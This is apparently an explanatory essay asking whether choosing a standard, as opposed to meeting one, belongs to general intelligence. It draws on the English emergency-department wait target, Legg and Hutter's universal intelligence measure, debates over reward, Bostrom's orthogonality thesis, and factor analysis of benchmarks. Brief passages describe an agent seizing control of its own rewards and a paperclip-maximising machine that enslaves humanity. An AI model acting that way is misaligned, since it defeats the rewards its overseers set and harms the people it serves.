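# Meeting a standard and choosing one: is the gap between them a measure of general intelligence?

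## What it means to meet a standard and to choose one

Researchers and companies nearly always judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems against a standard that somebody chose beforehand, such as a test score, a pass mark or a stated problem. Choosing a standard seems different from meeting one. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether general intelligence, roughly the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks, includes the ability to choose standards. They also disagree about whether anyone could measure how well a machine chooses them.

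A hospital's managers might ask one adviser to cut the average wait in the emergency department. This adviser can begin at once by finding out where patients queue, moving a nurse or two and checking whether the average comes down. If the managers tell another adviser only that the department needs help, that adviser must first choose whether to judge it by waits, deaths or complaints. The choice matters because it changes which patients get the staff's time. The quickest way to bring down the average wait may be to treat the many people with sprained ankles, while preventing deaths means spending the same hours on the few with chest pain. Complaints may depend mostly on how the receptionist speaks to people.

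In the early 2000s the government chose waiting time as a standard for English emergency departments. To meet it, doctors and managers had to ensure that nearly all patients went home, to a ward or to another hospital within four hours of arriving, and managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates that the policy cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%. Results on other measures were more mixed. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports more testing and a 12% rise in the chance that doctors would admit a patient. Visits also bunched suspiciously, and were two and a half times as likely to end in the last ten minutes before the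 cutoff as in any other ten-minute window. According to the review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, critics objected that the target measured only process and encouraged cheating. Officials were again choosing a standard when they lowered the required share of patients from 98% to 95% in 2010 and made the target one of several indicators in 2011.

### Standards, benchmarks, rewards and proxies

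A standard is whatever decides how good a result is, such as a score, a reward, a pass mark or a stated aim. A benchmark is a narrower kind of standard, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) defines it, in terms others have since adapted, as a dataset combined with a metric that reduces many successes and failures to one number. A community of researchers must also adopt the combination as a shared basis for comparison, so human choice is part of the definition. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, explains that people first choose the tasks, data and metrics, and the test then runs without them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards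 institute NIST, describes a draft guide that follows the same order, with evaluators setting objectives and choosing benchmarks before any testing.

An objective function is the quantity that a learning system's designers train it to increase or reduce. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses it to distinguish learning from other kinds of change. A robot's joints wear down with use, but we don't call that learning because no measure of performance improves. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the objective function adds up rewards, which are numbers that mark how good each situation is. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the system reaches its goal and 0 everywhere else. Later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a goal three steps away is worth about 0.73 now. A different goal would change these values, but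 the calculation doesn't determine which goal the system should have.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, as a short wait stands in for good care.

*Training* a present-day AI model involves all of these. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm first adjusts the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes on vast quantities of text and other data. Developers then reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that they can verify. They alternate between this further training and testing until the results meet their specifications. The developers set the objective, the rewards and the specifications, and the model learns to score well on them.

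### Four things that choosing a standard can mean

Sometimes the aim is already fixed and someone has to choose a proxy for it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* discusses a target for British ambulances to respond to life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target was a proxy for saving lives, and the case for it rested on clinical evidence that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 a year among people under 75 with acute heart attacks.

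Picking a proxy is harder than that example suggests. Suppose the hospital's adviser wants fewer deaths and proposes to track patient satisfaction, the closest measure to counting complaints. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, analysed survey answers from 51,946 American adults. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* reports that the most satisfied patients in that study had higher mortality, more hospital admissions and higher spending. Yet Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a comparison by Harvard researchers in which hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had *lower* mortality. Both findings can be true, since one compares patients and the other compares hospitals, but they support opposite conclusions about the adviser's proposal. A proxy can also become unreliable after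 people adopt it. New Zealand set its own emergency target, of six hours, in 2009, and Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, set out to explain why gaming of the target varied between organisations and over time.

Choosing a standard can also mean working out someone's unstated aim. Managers who say only that their department needs help may be worried about an inspection, a hostile local newspaper or the number of nurses resigning. An adviser has to find out which, and there is more or less a right answer, though the managers may recognise it only when they see a plan they dislike. Training on human feedback is similar in that people can often say which of two answers they prefer without being able to write down the rule they are applying.

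Someone also has to choose which problem to work on. Patients may be stuck in the emergency department because the wards upstairs have no free beds, or they may have come because they could not see a family doctor. In either case, even a perfect reorganisation of the emergency department would not fix the cause. Scientists face this choice constantly, and they use the term "research taste" for judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Research taste is difficult to assess, partly because people rarely find out what the neglected project would have yielded.

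Finally, someone may be choosing final ends, the things a person pursues for their own sake and not as a means to something else. The researchers who studied the English target put the cost of extending a life by one year at about $43,000, and judged the policy cost-effective. More hospital records would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't settle whether a year of life is worth that much public money, or whether a year for a patient of 85 should count the same as a year for a child. Gershman takes some less serious examples of final ends from the Guinness Book of World Records, including the goal of a man who had visited 46,495 pubs. Gershman writes that such goals are essentially arbitrary, in that no further purpose dictates them, but that people pursue them doggedly.

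Evidence about one of these activities need not apply to the others, because they call for different knowledge and people check them in different ways. A statistician can test a proxy against the outcome it stands for, as Gruber and colleagues in effect did with waits and deaths. Testing a guess about someone's unstated aim means going back to that person. It may take years to learn whether a choice of problem was good, and philosophers dispute whether any evidence could show that a final end was the wrong one. An AI system that reliably picks the better of two proxies for survival has shown some grasp of medicine and statistics, but it has not shown that it would notice the full wards upstairs.

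The same caution applies to evidence about people. Gershman recounts an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Most children took an easy pencil when the researchers told them to fetch one, but they preferred to jump when the researchers suggested getting the pencil as a game. This is good evidence that young children readily make up their own goals, but it doesn't show that they could choose a sound measure for a hospital. The four abilities may still go together, in people or in machines, but somebody would have to test for that.

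### Three readings of the question

Whether the gap between meeting and choosing a standard measures general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" and "gap" mean, and neither term has a settled meaning. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* collects several rival accounts of general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the standard. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels based on what a system can do, but did not specify which tasks should count. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. Anyone who wants to test for it must therefore first choose a standard.

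One way to read the question is as asking whether meeting a standard and choosing one are different kinds of ability. The philosopher Sasha Mudd argued along these lines in an essay for the magazine Aeon in October 2026. According to the summary in *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026), Mudd argues that much of the AI field has adopted David Hume's picture of reason as a servant that finds means to ends it did not set, and has lost Immanuel Kant's question of whether the end is worth pursuing. If the abilities do differ in kind, a system could keep improving at given tasks indefinitely without getting any better at judging which ends are worth pursuing. Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary with the same title as Mudd's essay, praises its account of the two philosophers but rejects its conclusion.

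The "gap" can also be taken literally, as one score minus another. If a system scores 90 out of 100 for meeting standards and 60 for choosing them, the gap is 30. But a system that scores 40 and 10 has the same gap and is much worse at both, so the difference alone would be a strange measure of intelligence, whatever it might show about a system's profile. The subtraction also requires scoring choices on a scale comparable with the one used for performance. This gap is easy to confuse with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", the tendency of tests before release to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The evaluation gap compares how well a system meets a standard in a test with how well it does so in real work, and doesn't cover how well it chooses one.

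Whether people or machines choose the standard is a separate question from how well either can choose. On Neely's account, Mudd holds that when people define intelligence as optimisation, whoever or whatever controls the objective function ends up setting the ends without anyone noticing, and aims such as profit, speed and engagement become fixed as defaults. Neely, who advises companies, sees the same pattern in business, where a team picks a metric because it is easy to measure, a trial succeeds against it, and eighteen months later nobody can say who decided that the system should pursue it. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will be of fundamental importance under the EU's AI Act for classifying which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so the people who select the benchmarks gain some influence over that classification. Even if a machine chose very well, people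 might still want to keep the decision, if only because they could otherwise lose confidence in what Mudd, quoted by Downes, calls "the older, harder activity of asking what ends deserve our allegiance".

There are four competing views of how intelligence relates to meeting and choosing standards. The first is that intelligence is simply success at goals supplied from outside. The second, closely related, is that benchmark scores track general intelligence, however philosophers define the term. The third is that intelligence includes judging which ends are worth pursuing, and the fourth is that it includes finding problems and making new goals.

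The views differ on two points. The more basic one is whether choosing a standard reduces to optimising a given one, that is, to finding actions that score well under rules someone else has set. Gershman thinks the ability to make new objective functions may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence, but grants that one can always rewrite a system that picks its own goals as a system with one fixed task and a longer description of its situation. Gershman still separates choosing a goal from pursuing it because this makes the computation easier and fits human psychology better.

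They also disagree about whether a test can score how well a system chooses its goals. Those who trust benchmarks have reason to expect that a good enough test could. Those who stress the judgement of ends can reply that the tester would first have to know which ends were right. Gershman's mathematics does not solve this problem, because within it any rule for selecting goals is as good as any other "in the narrow technical sense". Gershman therefore needs other reasons to prefer some rules, including that they lead a system to pursue a broad range of goals and that the system cannot satisfy them by deceiving itself.

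## The view that intelligence is success at goals supplied from outside

The simplest account of intelligence leaves out the choice of standards. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, we can call an action clever or stupid only if we know the goal. A basketball player who misses easy shots is playing badly if the goal is to win, but shrewdly if the player has taken a bribe to lose. Pinker follows Hume in holding that the goal itself is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so somebody has to build it into a machine from outside. When the writer Martin Ford asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell to define artificial intelligence in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, Russell gave what he called the standard definition, that an entity is intelligent to the extent that one can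 expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

This definition covers people, squirrels and software equally, and an observer can apply it by looking at results. But Pinker concludes from it that the phrase "general intelligence" is meaningless. He reasons that the same strategy can be smart for one goal and stupid for another, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Keeping both the definition and the word "general" requires a way to combine success at many goals into one measure.

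### Combining many goals into one score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a measure. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and other experts and took the common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards, as a dog trainer would, because a machine may understand spoken instructions no better than a dog does. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count can discover this and change its guess.

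The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity.

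There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

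Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (real games would need far longer programs), and that two agents earned these rewards in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The specialist scores 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.375, and the all-rounder scores 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.55. A plain average of the three rewards would put the specialist ahead, 0.6 to 0.5.

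Legg and Hutter reason that a real specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, would also score very low on the full formula because it could do nothing else. A crude program that only records which action brought a reward after each observation would score higher. They are unsure how well people would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The highest possible score would go to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

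The scheme requires that the agent cannot choose what earns the reward. Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would become "meaningless" if an agent controlled its own rewards, since the perfect agent would award itself the maximum for ever. They compare this to a person taking drugs.

This idea of intelligence covers much of what people mean by choosing a standard, though it may sound narrow. Legg and Hutter answer that creativity counts insofar as it improves performance in some well-defined environment. The same reply works for the adviser to a struggling emergency department. If the reward depends on how many patients survive, an adviser who tracks satisfaction when it should have tracked infections will earn less reward. Another environment could reward the adviser for finding out what the managers really wanted, or for noticing that the wards upstairs were full. So choosing good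 proxies, interpreting vague requests and picking the right problem can all count under the formula, as long as a more basic standard determines what success is. Only the choice of final ends is left out. This is probably the best argument for the view, because most apparent counterexamples become harder tests of the same ability.

### One reward or several

Legg and Hutter get generality by adding up results from many environments. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that maximising one reward in one rich enough environment would produce it. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness may need enough language to predict a mess from conversation, and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.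 The hypothesis is that all the abilities associated with intelligence arise because they help to maximise reward.

The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the older "reward hypothesis", which lecture slides from McGill University (2022) quote alongside it. The older hypothesis says that all goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It concerns what rewards can express, and mathematicians have studied it separately. Silver and colleagues are interested in which abilities would emerge in a system that pursued some reward, and they think the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. Even an agent that earned a point for each round pebble might study tides, invent quarrying tools and found a corporation to collect pebbles.

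Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing otherwise. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shapes and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them all at once and found new opening sequences. But the goal of Go is unusually clear, and Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment. They conjecture that the result extends to the natural world, but give no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn there. Other slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment.

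In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising a single number could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language. They object that intelligent beings usually have several conflicting aims, and that a single number hides the conflict. An animal must deal with pain at once but can put off hunger for hours or days. Silver and colleagues had said that one reward could represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot select some reasonable compromises.

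For example, suppose one plan for the emergency department scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. In any weighted average of the two scores, the compromise earns 4 and the better of the two extreme plans earns at least 5. No weighting selects the compromise, although most managers would. Multiplying the two scores would select it, so the problem so far is only with adding them. Vamplew and colleagues also point to preferences that no single number can represent, such as a rule that even the smallest gain in safety outranks any gain in speed.

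Combining the objectives also discards information that the agent may need later. If managers decide that speed now matters more, an agent that has seen only the combined number has no basis for adjusting, while one that kept the scores separate could adjust almost immediately. The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a related difficulty. A designer who wants a bird to sing well might reward it for good singing, but that reward will also affect how the bird divides its day between singing practice and foraging.

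Evolution gives Silver and colleagues a partial answer. In their terms, it maximises reproductive success, and it has produced animals with many separate drives. Vamplew and colleagues grant that an artificial agent might also develop several internal rewards that serve one external reward, but they think it more practical to design the separate rewards directly.

The two camps disagree about how many numbers a reward should contain, but not really about where it comes from. Vamplew and colleagues write that all the goals of an artificial general intelligence "will have to come from humans", and they complain that Silver and colleagues give no guidance on which reward would be suitable. Because they expect people to specify the wrong trade-offs at first and to change their minds later, they propose a cycle in which an overseer reviews what the system did and adjusts its priorities. The overseer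 could be a person, another AI system or the system itself. The last option is slightly at odds with their claim that all goals must come from humans, since a system that revised its own priorities would be doing some of the choosing.

### Why final ends fall outside

Vamplew and colleagues were alarmed by the pebble collector. It reminded them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity to do so. One might hope that a machine clever enough to found a corporation would also be clever enough to see that pebbles aren't worth the trouble. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that there is no reason to expect this. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent system might care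 only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. (Silver and colleagues also call intelligence "orthogonal" to the goal, but they mean that many different rewards would produce similar abilities.)

Bostrom's thesis has possible exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

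Bostrom has several replies to the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is worth wanting and then want it. If Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, the discovery alone would not move the being to act. If Hume was wrong, the being might still have other desires strong enough to override what it had learned. Or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still plan flawlessly and so be highly intelligent.

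This puts the choice of final ends outside intelligence largely by definition. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, because he considers this the ability that matters most for predicting what a powerful system will do. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about ends can accept the whole argument and still call the sand-counter a brilliant planner of limited intelligence. The more substantial claim is that skill at planning would not by itself bring good ends with it, and this claim does not depend on how "intelligence" is defined.

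A planner might still have reasons to change its final goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. The agent would judge the new goal by how well it serves the old ones. If all changes of final goals worked like this, the view could largely account for them.

### Learning new skills

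A system can also be good at attaining goals because its designers prepared it for them. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this the central objection to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, a system can become highly skilled at almost any task and still be unable to handle a new one. Chollet therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence. He defines intelligence itself as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before.

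If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and both end up solving 80% of a set of puzzles, a test of skill will rank them equally. But if one needed ten practice puzzles and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for this difference, because a slow learner misses out on reward while it is learning. They don't count computing resources, arguing that nobody would think a rat with human problem-solving abilities was more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell does take the machine's limits into account. He looks for the best possible program for a particular machine in a particular environment, given that the world may change before a slow calculation finishes.

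Chollet's definition still takes the standard as given. He created ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to put the definition into practice, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the resulting benchmarks as easy for people and resistant to memorisation. In the original puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Because nobody states the rule, the task resembles working out what a vague client wants. But the puzzle's author has already decided which answer is correct, so a solver who finds a different rule that also fits the examples will fail if it produces a different grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and that it leaves open whether intelligence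 is anything more than doing well at tasks set by others.

Other writers think that something is missing but don't agree on what. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency based on biology, observes that an AI system can gain skill on a fixed benchmark without constructing any of the tasks or keeping itself alive. It proposes dividing the skill gained by the data, energy, development and time required, then multiplying by a term for how well the system maintains itself. This adds survival to the standard, but the skill in the formula is still improvement on a performance measure that somebody specified in advance.

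### Who chooses the weights

Legg and Hutter's formula seems to avoid favouring anyone's standard by including every goal that a program can describe. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no system with finite resources could perform well across so many tasks. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out, in reply to earlier critics who cited the theorem, that it assumes all environments count equally, whereas their formula gives simple ones more weight.

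The answer is fair, but it depends heavily on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

Even those who accept it face a further difficulty, because an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a description a million bits long. In the formula, though, complexity is an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Suppose that on another machine chess had a complexity of 1 and the coin game a complexity of 3. The specialist in the earlier example would then score 0.675 and the all-rounder 0.325,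 which reverses their order although neither has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could shift like this, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter worked out how large the effect could be if the choice of machine were unrestricted. They imagine a world in which whatever AIXI would do first leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this world 99% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores no more than 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They use a similar construction to show that an agent that does nothing at all can come arbitrarily close to the top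 score. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

Someone has to choose a standard before the measure can rank anything, which is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a usable test, and anyone who runs such a test has to pick a specific reference machine.

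A defender can reply that every measurement depends on conventions, and that length isn't subjective just because people had to agree on the metre. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no sensible tester would use one that gave nearly all the weight to a single bizarre world. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, offers a more general defence, taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When scientists replace a vague everyday word with a precise one, they should ask whether the new definition is more satisfactory than its rivals, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct. They should judge it by its exactness, simplicity, usefulness in science and similarity to what people already meant. Zoologists, for example, did well to stop counting whales as fish, even though many people did.

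The comparison with the metre doesn't quite work. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller, but switching reference machines can reverse a ranking. The weights are more like the points table in a decathlon, where a different table could produce a different winner. Organisers can have good reasons for their table, and it can be useful, but they can't derive it from the athletes' performances. Nor has anyone found a neutral way to pick the machine. Leike and Hutter describe one mathematical attempt that failed, and note that requiring a short translation to and from some trusted machine still means choosing the trusted machine.

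Leike and Hutter's result undermines the hope that a formula could remove the need for people to choose a standard, but it doesn't show that intelligence includes the ability to choose one. People had to choose a temperature scale too, and that doesn't imply that hot objects make choices. The result also doesn't affect Pinker's and Russell's definitions, since neither claimed to rank all possible agents on one scale. Carnap's requirement of similarity to ordinary usage is the more serious test for those definitions. Many people would hesitate to call a man intelligent if he planned flawlessly and arranged to suffer every Tuesday. A definition that has to call him highly intelligent can justify this departure from ordinary usage only by being more useful.

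## The view that benchmark scores track general intelligence

Many AI researchers prefer test results to arguments about definitions. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, now known as *g*, explained this. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text, show a similar pattern. A model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at programming and science questions too. Those who trust benchmarks conclude that the scores reflect something broader than the tests themselves, so they expect a model with high scores to do well even at work that no test covers.

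### Finding a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. For every pair of tests they calculate a correlation, a number that is 0 when the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise exactly in step. Then they look for a single hidden quantity, a general factor, that could account for all the correlations at once. With the scores on a common scale, the simplest version is:

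score on a test = the test's loading × the model's general factor + a remainder

A loading near 1 means scores on the test track the factor closely. The remainder of each score reflects luck and any skills that only that test requires. If the remainders are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

If mathematics and programming scores have a correlation of 0.72, mathematics and translation 0.63, and programming and translation 0.56, a single factor with loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for translation reproduces all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. The exact fit is little evidence for a single factor, because with three tests there are as many loadings to adjust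 as correlations to match. Ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so a single factor can easily fail to fit. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis, a method from psychology, to find out what abilities language models have and how to test them more efficiently. Scores from 29 models on 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but explaining them took three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and the basic prediction of text. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their data fitted a factor they named "Artificial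 General Ability", which loaded heavily on every benchmark, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor measured more than model size, which explained only 25% of its variation.

Later work has mostly found one large factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reported that a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across dozens of public models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports 75% for eight kinds of task in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same share for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, each with a loading above 0.76. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a lower share, about half, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Epoch used a more varied set of benchmarks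 and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its large first factor as evidence of a "general capability" and also as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing under different names. Scores on such benchmarks would agree closely but would not show how models differ in abilities that none of the benchmarks measure.

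Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations. Among children aged five to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a table that includes small models from 2019 and large ones from 2025 will show nearly every ability rising together, whether or not the abilities are connected. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings, and the median for pairs of benchmarks of the same kind differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs of different kinds. But it warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates tend to produce higher correlations, and that benchmarks might give less similar rankings for models from a single year.

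### Why the scores rise together

Epoch distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do a bit of everything. The benchmark tables would look about the same in either world.

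The second-largest component of Epoch's data favours models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents. If the deep view were correct, one might have expected their skill at programming to make them exceptional at advanced mathematics too, but it had not. Epoch calls this weak evidence for the contingent view, and the component was barely larger than chance would produce. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, though training on that data could also improve other abilities.

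If one deep ability underlies test scores, better scores should bring better judgement about which standards to aim for, even if no developer tried to teach it. If developers instead add abilities one by one, that judgement will improve only when somebody finds a way to train it and thinks it worth paying for.

### Two ways to compute a single score

Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the general pattern to compare models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat exams of unequal difficulty. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likens it to chess ratings, which one can assign to puzzles as well as to players. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives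 the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with capabilities near 145 well, but it is less useful for much stronger or weaker ones, which all score close to 100% or 0%.

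Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The formula assigns each model a single capability value, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot provide independent evidence of one. The index also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and says that the group looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It acknowledges that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models' capability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and describes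 the hidden trait as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks. That description fits the calculation, but whether it undermines the index depends on what else the propensity predicts.

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues start from a theory of human abilities instead of correlations between models. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists have built from decades of factor analysis of human test results. They take ten abilities from it, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

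The scores for the ten abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, as Vamplew and colleagues might prefer, the total would have been zero. None of the ten abilities involves deciding which problems or aims are worth pursuing. This is unsurprising, because the psychologists whose work underlies the theory mostly gave people questions whose answers the examiners already knew.

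### Work with a loosely stated aim

A benchmark score would be more impressive if it predicted performance on jobs whose requirements nobody had fully written down. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) built the Remote Labor Index to test AI systems on such jobs, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation and data analysis. A client's brief never specifies everything that makes a floor plan or an advertisement acceptable, so the system has to infer many of the requirements. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with the work a paid professional delivered for the same project. The index measures how often the AI's version is at least as good.

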